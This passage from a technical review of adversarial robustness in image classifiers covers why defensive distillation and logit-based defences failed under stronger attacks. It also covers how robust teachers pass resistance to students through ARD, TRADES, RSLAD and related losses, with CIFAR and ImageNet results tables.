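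Attackers also don't need the defended network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) shows that adversarial examples crafted on a surrogate can fool the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner's examples also transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one, though reliable transfer took a margin of about 40 between the target class's logit and the next highest, compared with 20 when attacking an undefended network. The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) needs even less information, using only the predicted class, and it fooled distilled and undistilled networks with input changes of similar size.

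### Did the soft labels matter at all?

Papernot and colleagues had trained an MNIST network with label smoothing, which treats all the wrong classes alike, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that soft labels had worked because they contain information about how the classes relate to one another. But the label-smoothed network probably also differed from the one trained on soft labels in its training temperature, which alone could explain the result.

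Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, removed the teacher from defensive distillation. They trained one network on hard labels at a high temperature, then set the temperature to 1 for use. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy and resistance to attack were about the same as with full defensive distillation. This is the best evidence that dark knowledge contributed little or nothing to the defence, since the network never saw a soft label.

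They also explained why some simple attacks still worked. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is that class's probability minus its label. An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss for the true class, where the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack tries to lower the loss for a wrong class, where it is 0 − 1 = −1, which is as strong as it can be. In a two-digit version of MNIST, a one-step targeted attack got through. (This doesn't fit neatly with Carlini and Wagner, who reported that the fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by T, and couldn't explain why.)

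Katzir and Elovici drew two broader conclusions that don't follow. They said they had proved that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks, but their proof covers only one gradient. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can run a targeted attack for each one and keep the result closest to the original input. They also argued that a defence can block targeted attacks only by destroying the gradients a network needs to learn, but adversarially trained networks keep usable gradients and still resist many attacks.

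### The 2017 revision

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that the original method had masked gradients, and they revised it. In their version, both networks use T = 1, and the second has an extra class for outliers. The first network processes each training image about 20 times with dropout on, and the variance of its logits, σ, measures its uncertainty about the image. The image's new label assigns α × σ/σ_max to the outlier class, the rest to the correct class, and zero to every other class.

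With the paper's setting of α = 0.9, an image with a third of the largest variance gets 0.7 for the correct class and 0.3 for the outlier class. A 7 that looks like a 1 may get a high outlier score, but the label doesn't show which digit it resembles. The revised method therefore drops the information about similarity between classes that motivated the original.

The defence lowered accuracy on MNIST from 98.41% to 97.28%. The defended network classified many slightly altered images correctly or flagged them as outliers, but its protection weakened as the changes grew. Attacks transferred from another network worked about as well as direct ones, which suggests less gradient masking than before. The optimisation attack still often succeeded at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary, and a small test on handwritten digits is weak evidence that the method would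 work on photographs.

### Shrinking the logits

Adversarially trained networks have smaller logit gaps than ordinary ones, as Seguin and colleagues found. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, asked whether making the logits smaller would be enough to make a network robust, without the cost of generating adversarial examples. They started from the ratio that sets the distance to another class, in the version for attacks that may change every pixel by up to ε:

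ε > (z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zⱼ‖₁

Adversarial training shrinks both the logit gap and the gradient difference, but it shrinks the gradient difference much more, so the ratio of the first to the second rises. Shafahi and colleagues tried two ways to reproduce this effect. Label smoothing limits the logit gap by training the network to make less confident predictions. Logit squeezing adds a penalty, β‖z‖, to the usual loss, where ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits in a training batch.

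Squeezing may not work by itself, because a network can satisfy the penalty by scaling down its last layer. This divides the gap and the gradients by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. Defensive distillation scales both up, which also leaves the ratio unchanged.

Neither method made networks robust by itself. On MNIST, a 40-step attack reduced accuracy to 0.00% for every network trained with only smoothing or only squeezing. Results were far better when Shafahi and colleagues also added random noise to the training images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with each colour value changed by at most 8 steps out of 255.

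| Training | Clean | One step | 20 steps, cross-entropy | 20 steps, logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.25 | 56.22 | 45.84 | 46.90 |
| Label smoothing and noise | 90.70 | 64.77 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 90.49 | 72.08 | 52.30 | 49.73 |

Both regularised networks seem to beat adversarial training until the attack changes. Switching the attack's objective from cross-entropy to the logit margin lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by 13 points, to below that of the adversarially trained network. The squeezed network's accuracy fell by 20 points when the attack went from one step to 20, and was down to 40.94% at 1,000 steps. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training was more robust against attacks this strong. They still argued that squeezing wasn't masking gradients, because the loss around sample images looked smooth and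 an attack with no limit on perturbation size reduced accuracy to zero.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had tested logit squeezing with noise a year earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. They tuned each attack's step size and number of steps, and restarted it from many random points. The table compares accuracy under the usual attack settings with accuracy under their strongest attack, on 1,000 test images per dataset. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to different unaltered images, while adversarial logit pairing trains it to give similar logits to each image and an attacked copy.

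| Training | MNIST, usual attack | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, usual attack | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |

Logit squeezing looks much better than adversarial training under the usual attack on CIFAR-10, but it is clearly worse under the strongest attack. On MNIST, using more and larger steps cut the squeezed network's accuracy to 39.0%, and lowering it to 5.0% took 10,000 restarts per image. Plots of the loss showed many separate peaks around an image, so an attack that climbs from one starting point usually stops at a low peak.

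These results don't directly refute the later ones, because Mosbach and colleagues allowed changes twice as large on CIFAR-10 and used a much weaker squeezing penalty. But Shafahi and colleagues reported nine restarts, which is very few compared with 10,000. Their 40.94% is best read as an upper limit on the network's robustness, and the real figure could be much lower.

### Adversarial logit pairing

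Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced all three logit methods in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). The method in the title was the one they recommended most. It adds a term to the loss:

L(x, y) + λ D(z(x), z(x + δ))

Here x + δ is an adversarial version of image x, and D measures the distance between the two sets of logits. The network has to keep the score of every class steady under attack, including the wrong classes. If an attack slightly raises the "cat" score for an image of a car, the penalty applies even when the network still classifies the image as a car.

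On ImageNet, the paper reported 27.9% accuracy against targeted attacks that could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, compared with 1.5% for standard adversarial training. It described the result as a 20-fold improvement over the previous state of the art.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran an ordinary iterative attack on the released network for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of the images to the attacker's chosen class. Just raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the code released with the defence lowered accuracy significantly.

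Kannan's group said the published figures came from other networks that they hadn't released, so the 0.6% doesn't strictly refute the 27.9%. But Mosbach and colleagues tested a second released network, fine-tuned for Tiny ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. The original claim is hard to believe because both networks tested failed.

Adversarial logit pairing did better in the experiments on smaller images, where it slightly outperformed adversarial training even under the strongest attack. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 was 4 points, or 40 images. Mosbach and colleagues weren't sure whether this advantage came from real robustness or from more distortion of the loss. Unlike the other two logit methods, it generates adversarial examples during training, which probably explains most of its success.

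### Guided complement entropy

Guided complement entropy tries to make networks robust by erasing the similarities between classes that defensive distillation was supposed to work by preserving. It builds on *Complement Objective Training* (2019), which rescales the wrong-class probabilities to sum to 1 and trains the network to make them equal. The reasoning is that if no wrong class is more probable than the others, none can easily overtake the correct one.

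Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, turned this into a single loss. If p_t is the probability of the true class and p̂ⱼ the rescaled probability of wrong class j, then for each image

loss = p_tᵅ × Σ_{j≠t} p̂ⱼ log p̂ⱼ / log(K − 1)

The sum is the negative entropy of the probabilities distributed among the wrong classes, so the fraction ranges from −1, when those classes are equally likely, to 0, when one of them has all the wrong-class probability. The factor p_tᵅ guides training by keeping the loss small in magnitude while the network gives the true class a low probability. Chen and colleagues used α = 1/3 in their robustness tests.

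For the car seen from the front, where cat is twenty times as probable as bicycle, the loss is −0.27. It would be −0.98 if the two were equally probable. Training therefore pushes the network to remove the headlights' resemblance to a cat's eyes from its output, much as label smoothing does.

The published CIFAR-10 results alone are enough to reject the method as a defence. When pixel values could change by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 10 out of 255), the method raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 14.76% to 41.22%. Under a 40-step attack with a random start, accuracy was 5.91%, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, it was 0.8%.

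The MNIST figures look better but are odd in two ways. Carlini and Wagner's attack sets no limit on the size of the change, so it should succeed on every image, yet it failed on 25.6% of them. Under another iterative attack, raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered accuracy only from 34.49% to 33.45%. It is more likely that these attacks got stuck than that a third of the digits can withstand such large changes.

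Chen and colleagues also used their loss in place of cross-entropy in adversarial training. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.50% to 41.57%, a difference of seven images in 10,000. The method slightly improved ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 92.0% to 92.8%, so it may have some use as a regulariser.

### Networks that disagree about the wrong classes

An ensemble is a weak defence if one adversarial example fools all of its members. Pang and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). Making the members differ on the top class would have reduced accuracy, so they trained them to differ in the probabilities they gave to the other classes. An attack succeeds when the network chooses one of these wrong classes. If each network favours different ones, a change that makes one network classify a car as a cat should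 be less likely to have the same effect on another.

Their measure takes each network's wrong-class probabilities for an image and scales them to a list of length 1. These lists are the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity of the ensemble is

det(MᵀM)

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape the columns span. It is 0 if two networks have identical columns, and 1 if all the columns are at right angles. Probabilities can't be negative, so if two networks' columns are at right angles, the networks can't both give probability to the same wrong class.

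With two networks, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their columns. If both give the car seen from the front 0.047 for cat and 0.002 for bicycle, then c = 1 and the diversity is 0. If the second network swaps the two numbers, c is about 0.10 and the diversity is 0.99. The training objective rewards the logarithm of this determinant, along with the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction.

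The second network might give bicycle a higher probability because it relies more on the wheels, which would be useful diversity. It might also have learned an arbitrary bias towards bicycle, unrelated to the picture. The determinant is the same in both cases. The term also uses the outputs on training images and does not measure how far those images are from each network's decision boundary.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested this defence because, if it stops adversarial examples from transferring between networks, attacks built on a substitute network should fail. An attacker with full access doesn't need transfer and can follow the gradient of the ensemble's averaged output. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented this defence and twelve other published ones with attacks adapted to each.

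### What the failures have in common

These methods control the scores on the training images, or on copies with random noise. A network can produce the required scores in many ways, most of which leave adversarial examples close to those images. Adversarial training instead trains on adversarial examples directly, as does adversarial logit pairing, the only method here that kept most of its measured robustness on MNIST under the strongest attack.

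The early tests were also weak because they used attacks designed for ordinary networks, often with default settings. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several ways a defence can make gradients useless. They may be too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction. Distillation made them too small, while the bumpy loss around logit-squeezed networks is closer to the wrong-direction problem. The paper shows that this gradient masking also inflates CLEVER, a score meant to estimate the smallest change that could fool a network.

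*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes two easily checked signs of masking. The first is a large drop in accuracy when a stronger attack replaces a weaker one. With guided complement entropy, accuracy was 41% after one attack step and 6% after 40. The second is any accuracy left when the attack may change the image without limit, since it could then turn every picture plain grey. Passing the second test doesn't prove robustness. The squeezed CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues passed it but still lost 11 points of accuracy when the attack went from 20 steps to 1,000.

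Masking is also easy to produce on purpose. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combines label smoothing, random starting points and a one-step attack during training to create a network that masks its gradients without losing clean accuracy. To expose such networks, the paper's attack takes its direction from a second network that doesn't mask its gradients. The attack revealed signs of masking in three more recent defences: Feature Scattering, AvMixup and Mixup-Inference.

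## Can a robust teacher pass on robustness through its scores?

A student trained only on ordinary images can pick up much of a robust teacher's resistance to attack by matching its scores. In the most direct test, nearly all of that resistance depended on which classes got which scores. But the transfer is fragile, and some very robust teachers pass on almost no resistance this way. Most later methods therefore also attack the student during training and use the robust teacher's scores as better labels, which improves robustness by a few percentage points.

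### Distilling on clean images

Defensive distillation failed with an ordinary teacher. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) kept the distillation but used an adversarially trained teacher in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. Their students trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step attack. WRN is a WideResNet, a large network, and MobileNetV2 is a small one designed for phones.

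| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.75 | 0.0 | MobileNetV2 | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 76.54 | 44.46 | ResNet-18 | 76.13 | 40.13 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 76.54 | 44.46 | MobileNetV2 | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| Robust WRN | 84.41 | 45.75 | MobileNetV2 | 92.49 | 5.46 |
| Robust WRN (TRADES) | 84.92 | 56.61 | MobileNetV2 | 85.60 | 21.69 |

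Students distilled from the robust ResNet-18 kept 86% to 90% of its robust accuracy. Distillation would be a fast way to make robust networks, because adversarial training is slow and one teacher can be used for many students. On Seguin and colleagues' hardware, adversarial training took 18 hours and distillation took under 4.

A plausible reason clean images are enough is that a robust teacher can't rely on faint patterns that an attacker could erase. Its score for "cat" on a photo of a car has to come from something sturdier, such as the headlights. A student that relied on faint patterns would have trouble reproducing those scores across thousands of images, so training to match the scores pushes the student towards the sturdier features.

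The two WRN teachers were at least as robust as the ResNet-18 but passed on much less robustness. On CIFAR-100, a WRN teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with only 1.30%. Giving the hard label just 5% of the weight in the loss reduced the student's robust accuracy to 0.02%.

### Which scores carry the robustness?

Seguin and colleagues altered a robust teacher's logits before training a student on them, to find out which part was needed to make the student robust. Both models were ResNet-18s. The student again trained only on clean images, learning to match the logits directly. Each image had one fixed set of target logits, averaged over several croppings and batches.

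The table shows the four versions of the targets for one photo of a cat that the robust teacher misclassifies as a dog. The logits are invented and cover only four classes, but the accuracies, in per cent, are the measured averages for CIFAR-10.

| Targets | cat | dog | frog | ship | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | −1.5 | 75.2 | 30.4 |
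| All but the top logit shuffled | −1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 77.6 | 13.3 |
| Shuffled, mistakes corrected | 3.0 | −1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| Robust values, ordinary teacher's order | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | −1.5 | 87.9 | 0.0 |

Shuffling keeps the teacher's answer, its confidence and the set of values, and changes only which classes the lower values are assigned to. This reduced the student's robustness by 17 points, which was more than half of it. In ordinary distillation, by contrast, students of shuffled teachers kept a good part of their gain in accuracy.

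The remaining 13.3% robust accuracy could have come from the teacher's confidence in each image or from its mistakes, since the student still received both. The robust teacher misclassified 19.6% of its own training images, and a mistake like "dog" for this cat indicates which class the image resembles. To separate the two sources, Seguin and colleagues swapped the logits of the teacher's answer and the true class wherever the teacher was wrong. Robust accuracy fell to 0.1%, so a robust teacher's confidence alone passes on almost no robustness. The remaining robustness had come from the mistakes, much as Wallace's network learned to classify from another network's errors alone.

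The last row of the table tests whether the student needs the right values or the right order. For each image, the targets keep the robust teacher's values but follow an ordinary teacher's ranking of the classes. The resulting student had no robust accuracy. Targets with small logit gaps, which are typical of robust networks, are therefore not enough to make a student robust.

Seguin and colleagues also varied how many of the top logits they left unshuffled. Keeping the top three of the ten preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, and keeping the top seven preserved 99%. The three least likely classes hardly mattered, so this is not evidence for Hinton's claim that extremely improbable answers carry useful information. Replacing the lower logits with their average gave similar results to shuffling them.

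### Is the information about the class or about the image?

As in ordinary distillation, shuffling can't separate information about the class from information about the image, but another measurement by Seguin and colleagues helps. They measured how well two networks' class rankings agree for the same image, then for different images of the same class. Agreement fell more between robust networks than between ordinary ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so a robust network's ranking depends more on the individual image.

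The images with the most similar logits show the same pattern. In the robust network, they had similar colours and shapes even when they belonged to different classes, whereas in the ordinary network they mostly shared a class but looked quite different. Seguin and colleagues call this a promising lead but show only a few examples.

The result for the student given the ordinary teacher's ranking is also consistent with this explanation. Robust and ordinary networks have similar class averages, so that student still received reasonable information about which classes go together, but it lacked the robust teacher's ranking for each photo.

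However, this comparison is flawed because an ordinary teacher gets nearly all of its training images right, so using its order also removes the robust teacher's mistakes. The table has no student trained on targets with only those mistakes corrected, so we can't tell how much correcting them would reduce robustness by itself. The comparison between intact and shuffled targets is cleaner, since both keep the teacher's answers. But when the teacher was wrong, shuffling also moves the true class to a random place, so the 17 points don't purely reflect the effect of classes other than the true one.

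The experiments also cover one architecture and mainly one dataset, and robustness is measured with only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. More importantly, the students never train on adversarial examples. The teacher did, and it reached 41.5% while learning from hard labels. Detailed wrong-class scores can therefore teach a network some of what it would learn from adversarial training, but a network that trains on adversarial examples doesn't need those scores to become robust.

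### Why some robust teachers pass on nothing

A student's robustness depends heavily on how long its teacher trained. Students reached nearly 40% robust accuracy when the teacher had trained for 20 passes through the data, but 0% when it had trained for 200. The 200-pass teacher was still robust on test images, but its logit gaps on the training images had grown as large as an ordinary network's, and the student learns from the teacher's scores on those training images. Seguin and colleagues used the teacher from pass 40, which gave the best balance of clean and robust accuracy.

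This probably also explains the results with Goldblum's WRN teachers. A larger network fits its training images more closely, so its scores on them are nearly hard labels. The student of the first WRN apparently learned to be an ordinary network. It classified 92.49% of clean images correctly, eight points more than its teacher and close to the 93.53% of a student with an ordinary teacher.

Some of the lost information remains in very small probabilities. Matching the logits gives those probabilities full weight. With a teacher from pass 100, students that matched the logits were about 25 points more robust than students that matched the softmax output.

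### Attacking the student: ARD

Goldblum and colleagues' main method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), adds attacks to the student's training:

1. Attack the current student by changing a training image x by a small δ that raises its loss on the true class.
2. Give the teacher the unaltered image.
3. Train the student to give the altered image the scores that the teacher gave the unaltered one.

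If p is the teacher's output, q the student's, y the true class and T the temperature, the loss is

L = αT² KL(p(x) ‖ q(x + δ)) − (1 − α) log q_y(x)

The second term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes this term, but found lower values useful on harder tasks.

Suppose a robust teacher assigns an image of a car probabilities of 0.6 for car, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for bicycle, and under attack the student assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At T = 1, a hard label would push the student's car logit up by 0.5 and its cat logit down by 0.4. The teacher's label pushes them by only 0.1 each. The student is trained to keep its scores steady under attack while still giving cat some probability, since the headlights look a little like a cat's eyes.

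With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, ARD gave the MobileNetV2 student 50.22% robust accuracy, compared with 38.21% from distillation on clean images alone and 44.46% for the teacher itself. The student can be more robust than its teacher because the teacher labels only clean images, which it classifies correctly far more often than attacked ones. ARD also worked with the WRN teachers that had passed on little robustness through clean images.

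### TRADES: a network as its own teacher

A network can do something similar without a teacher. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a network's error under attack is the sum of two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images the network gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that an attack can make it misclassify. For the model that led RobustBench in April 2026, the two parts are 6.32% and 19.97%.

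Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part. If f is the network's output and x′ the attacked image, the loss is

L = −log f_y(x) + λ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The first term trains the network to classify the clean image correctly. The second uses the network's output on the clean image as a soft label for the attacked one, and the attack searches for the x′ that maximises this divergence. A larger λ makes the network more robust but usually somewhat less accurate.

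TRADES trains a network to give an attacked image class probabilities similar to those it gives the clean image. This soft label covers every class, so an attack that only raises the probability of "cat" on a photo of a car still incurs a penalty. But the label comes from the network itself, so it can't add information the network lacks, such as the resemblance between headlights and a cat's eyes. ARD takes its soft labels from a teacher, which can supply that information if it is a better network.

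Soft labels of this kind aren't always an improvement. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), TRADES had a higher cross-entropy loss under attack on the training data than adversarial training with hard labels. Soft labels computed from the paper's estimate of the optimal probabilities did reduce that loss.

### RSLAD: robust labels everywhere

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, compared these methods by where each one uses soft labels, then removed the hard label altogether. In their method, RSLAD, the teacher's clean output is the label for both the clean and the attacked image, and it also guides the attack:

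L = (1 − α) KL(p(x) ‖ q(x)) + α KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′))

Here x′ is the altered image on which the student's output differs most from p(x), and the temperature is 1. The table gives the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in per cent. The "best" column shows accuracy at the point in training when the network best resisted a simpler attack, and the "last" column shows it at the end of training. The teacher was a WRN with a robust accuracy of 53.08%.

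| Method | Label for the attacked image | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Hard label | 45.83 | 43.64 |
| TRADES | Student's own clean output | 49.23 | 49.27 |
| ARD | Teacher's clean output | 49.19 | 48.90 |
| Introspective distillation | Both of these outputs | 49.10 | 48.48 |
| RSLAD | Teacher's clean output | 51.49 | 51.32 |

Even with a teacher, ARD was no more robust than TRADES, though its clean accuracy was two points higher. RSLAD's lead is partly due to longer training. When Zi and colleagues trained ARD for the same 300 passes, it reached 49.70% robust accuracy. Using the teacher's scores only to guide the attack raised this to 50.35%, using them only in the training loss raised it to 49.94%, and doing both gave RSLAD's 51.49%.

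They also ran RSLAD with labels from three different sources:

| Soft labels | Clean | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67 | 47.88 | 43.92 |
| Ordinary teacher | 85.02 | 42.87 | 42.08 |
| Robust teacher | 83.38 | 51.49 | 51.32 |

The ordinary teacher did worse than label smoothing, which treats all wrong classes alike, so coming from a trained network is not enough to make soft labels good for robustness. The robust teacher's labels beat smoothing by 3.6 points at the best checkpoint and 7.4 at the end of training. That gap includes the effects of both the teacher's confidence in each image and its wrong-class pattern. Separating them would require a comparison with a shuffled version of the robust labels.

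A student trained here with an ordinary teacher's labels still reached 42.87%, whereas in clean-image distillation, a student that took its order of classes from an ordinary teacher had no robustness. The attacks during training supply most of the robustness. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports the same pattern for RSLAD, and also finds that mixing hard labels back in raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness.

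### Teachers the student outgrows

A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with each of six teachers. The student's robustness rose with the teacher's size up to the WRN-34-10, which is about 4.5 times as large as the student, and then fell. They attribute the fall to the larger teachers being too complex for the student to learn from. The student became more robust than its teacher when the teacher was also a ResNet-18.

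Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found another problem with methods that use the teacher to label the attacked image itself. The student generates those images against its own weaknesses, and they get harder as the student improves, so the teacher misclassifies more and more of them.

Their remedy, introspective adversarial distillation, distinguishes three cases:

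- If the teacher is right on both the clean and the attacked image, the student should trust it.
- If the teacher is right only on the clean image, the student should partly trust its own clean output.
- If the teacher is wrong on both, the student should rely on itself.

(They rule out a teacher that is wrong on the clean image but right on the attacked one, on the grounds that an attack only makes things worse. But the attack targets the student, so it could occasionally correct the teacher by accident.)

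In practice, a formula replaces the three cases. If the teacher gives the true class of the attacked image a probability P, the loss includes a TRADES-like term with weight 1 − P^β, where β is 0.1. The weight is 0.07 when P = 0.5 and rises to 0.37 when P = 0.01. In the simpler of the method's two versions, the teacher's own term keeps its full weight, so even a bad teacher still influences the student. The TRADES-like term is left out for the first 60 passes on CIFAR-10 because the student's own output isn't yet reliable.

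The gains are small. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher had a robust accuracy of 46.70%, compared with 48.05% for an ARD student and 48.66% for the introspective one. With a TRADES teacher, the introspective student's lead over ARD shrank to a quarter of a percentage point, and in Zi and colleagues' comparison it disappeared. The decline in the teacher's accuracy is well documented but doesn't seem to harm the student much, perhaps because ARD uses the teacher's outputs only on clean images.

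Later methods change the teacher's role in training. AdaAD uses the teacher to help generate the student's adversarial examples. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) also distils the teacher's gradients, which describe how its scores respond to small changes in the image. After an ordinary round of robust distillation, *CARD* (2026) searches for altered images on which teacher and student disagree, uses the student's predictions on them to improve the teacher, and then resumes training the student with the improved teacher.

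### The decoupled KL loss

TRADES, ARD and RSLAD all rely on the KL divergence. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, showed that it trains a network in two quite different ways at once, and that one of them gives very little weight to most wrong classes. (This split is unrelated to decoupled distillation, which separates the true class from the others.)

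Let u be the logits for the clean image, v those for the attacked image, and p and q the corresponding probabilities. The KL divergence then has the same gradients as

¼ Σⱼₖ wⱼₖ [(uⱼ − uₖ) − (vⱼ − vₖ)]² − Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ, where wⱼₖ = pⱼpₖ

The squared part compares the gap between each pair of classes before and after the attack. It adjusts only the clean logits, u, and treats the attacked logits, v, and the weights as fixed. The second part is cross-entropy with a soft label, and it adjusts only v. In ordinary distillation, the teacher's logits replace u. Since the teacher is frozen, the squared part then has no effect.

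*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method. As in the 2024 version, the squared part adjusts both sets of logits, and the weights come from the average output for the true class instead of the output for the single image. For the earlier example of the car seen from the front, the weights would come from the average over front and side views (0.950, 0.025 and 0.025) rather than the image's own probabilities (0.950, 0.047 and 0.002).

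| Pair of classes | Weight from this photo | Weight from the class average |
|---|---|---|
| car and cat | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| car and bicycle | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| cat and bicycle | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

If the weights come from the photo, the squared part barely changes when an attack alters the gap between car and bicycle. If they come from the class average, that gap counts as much as the gap between car and cat. The class average also protects against errors when the network mistakes this car for a cat, because it still concentrates on pairs that include "car", while weights from the photo concentrate on pairs that include "cat".

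Only the weights are averages. The loss still compares each image's own logit gaps, so this method doesn't erase the differences between images as label smoothing does.

On CIFAR-100, a WRN reached 30.29% robust accuracy with the ordinary KL loss and 30.20% with the decoupled form, consistent with the two being equivalent. Letting the squared part adjust both sides raised this to 30.42%. Adding the class-average weights raised it to 31.91%, with clean accuracy also up three points, so nearly all of the benefit came from the weights. Computing the averages at a temperature of 4, which spreads the weights further over the wrong classes, worked better than using a temperature of 1.

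### Robust overfitting and uneven classes

During adversarial training, robustness on test images often peaks and then declines while robustness on training images keeps rising, which researchers call robust overfitting. In Zi and colleagues' results, robust accuracy fell by 2.2 points from its peak to the end of training with hard labels, but by only 0.2 with RSLAD. It fell by 4.0 with label smoothing, so soft labels alone don't prevent robust overfitting.

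*Soften to Defend* (2024) treats overfitting as a problem of noisy labels. An attacked image may no longer fit its hard label well, and a network trained to match that label anyway starts to memorise. The method therefore refines the labels using the network's own predictions. Overfitting also makes the scores of a teacher taken from late in training useless to a student on the teacher's own training images.

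A single figure for robust accuracy can also hide classes that are much easier to attack than others. Seguin and colleagues found that when a network misclassifies an attacked image, it usually picks a class with a high average logit for images of the true class. Classes that resemble others, such as cat and dog, are therefore likely to be the easiest to attack. Cui and colleagues report that their loss widened the gap in average probability between the true class and the most probable wrong class for almost every class in CIFAR-100. That is encouraging, but a wider average gap doesn't prove that the weakest classes became more robust.

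### What the best results owe to soft labels

The leading recipes use soft labels, but most of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 has come from data and scale. Cui and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at RobustBench's usual limit on how much an attack can change an image.

| Dataset | Generated training images | KL loss | Generalised loss |
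|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.17 | 57.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 67.31 | 67.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 30.29 | 31.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 million | 38.83 | 39.37 |

Improving the loss added between 0.4 and 1.6 points, with smaller gains when there was more data. Runs that added images generated by a diffusion model scored 7 to 11 points higher, but they also used a somewhat smaller network and different training settings. The KL column also reports a TRADES-style soft-label method, so the comparison shows how little a better use of soft labels adds, not what would happen without them.

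The RobustBench leaderboard follows the same pattern. In an older copy on a web page titled *Initial Query*, the top two CIFAR-10 models had 71.07% and 70.69% robust accuracy, and both had trained on 50 million synthetic images. The model that led in April 2026 had 73.71% and used 300 million. For comparison, the weakest of the ten RobustBench models in *Auto-ART* (2026) scored 43.21%.

On ImageNet, by contrast, 29 of the 30 robust models that *VanillaBench* (2026) covers used no additional training data. One of them, a large transformer called MeanSparse Swin-L, reached 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. Extra data can't explain results like that, so architecture and size probably matter more on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* also finds that adversarially trained networks still have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

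Robust teachers are most useful when the final network has to be small. A ResNet-18 trained with RSLAD scored nearly six points higher than one trained with plain adversarial training, but a network at the top of the leaderboard has no stronger teacher to learn from.

Scaling up also has limits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws to 238 training runs, covering model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. A model trained using these laws beat the previous best on CIFAR-10 by 3 points. But the laws also predict that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to become as robust as people, so the paper calls for more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

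## Can watching or withholding the scores protect a classifier?

Neither watching nor withholding the scores reliably protects a classifier. A detector that monitors the scores can catch nearly every ordinary adversarial example, but attackers who know about the detector usually get past it. Withholding the scores can multiply the number of queries an attack needs by more than 200, but attackers who see only the predicted class still succeed. Defences against copying a model are similarly limited, and the strongest ones also make the model worse for honest users.

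### The log-odds test

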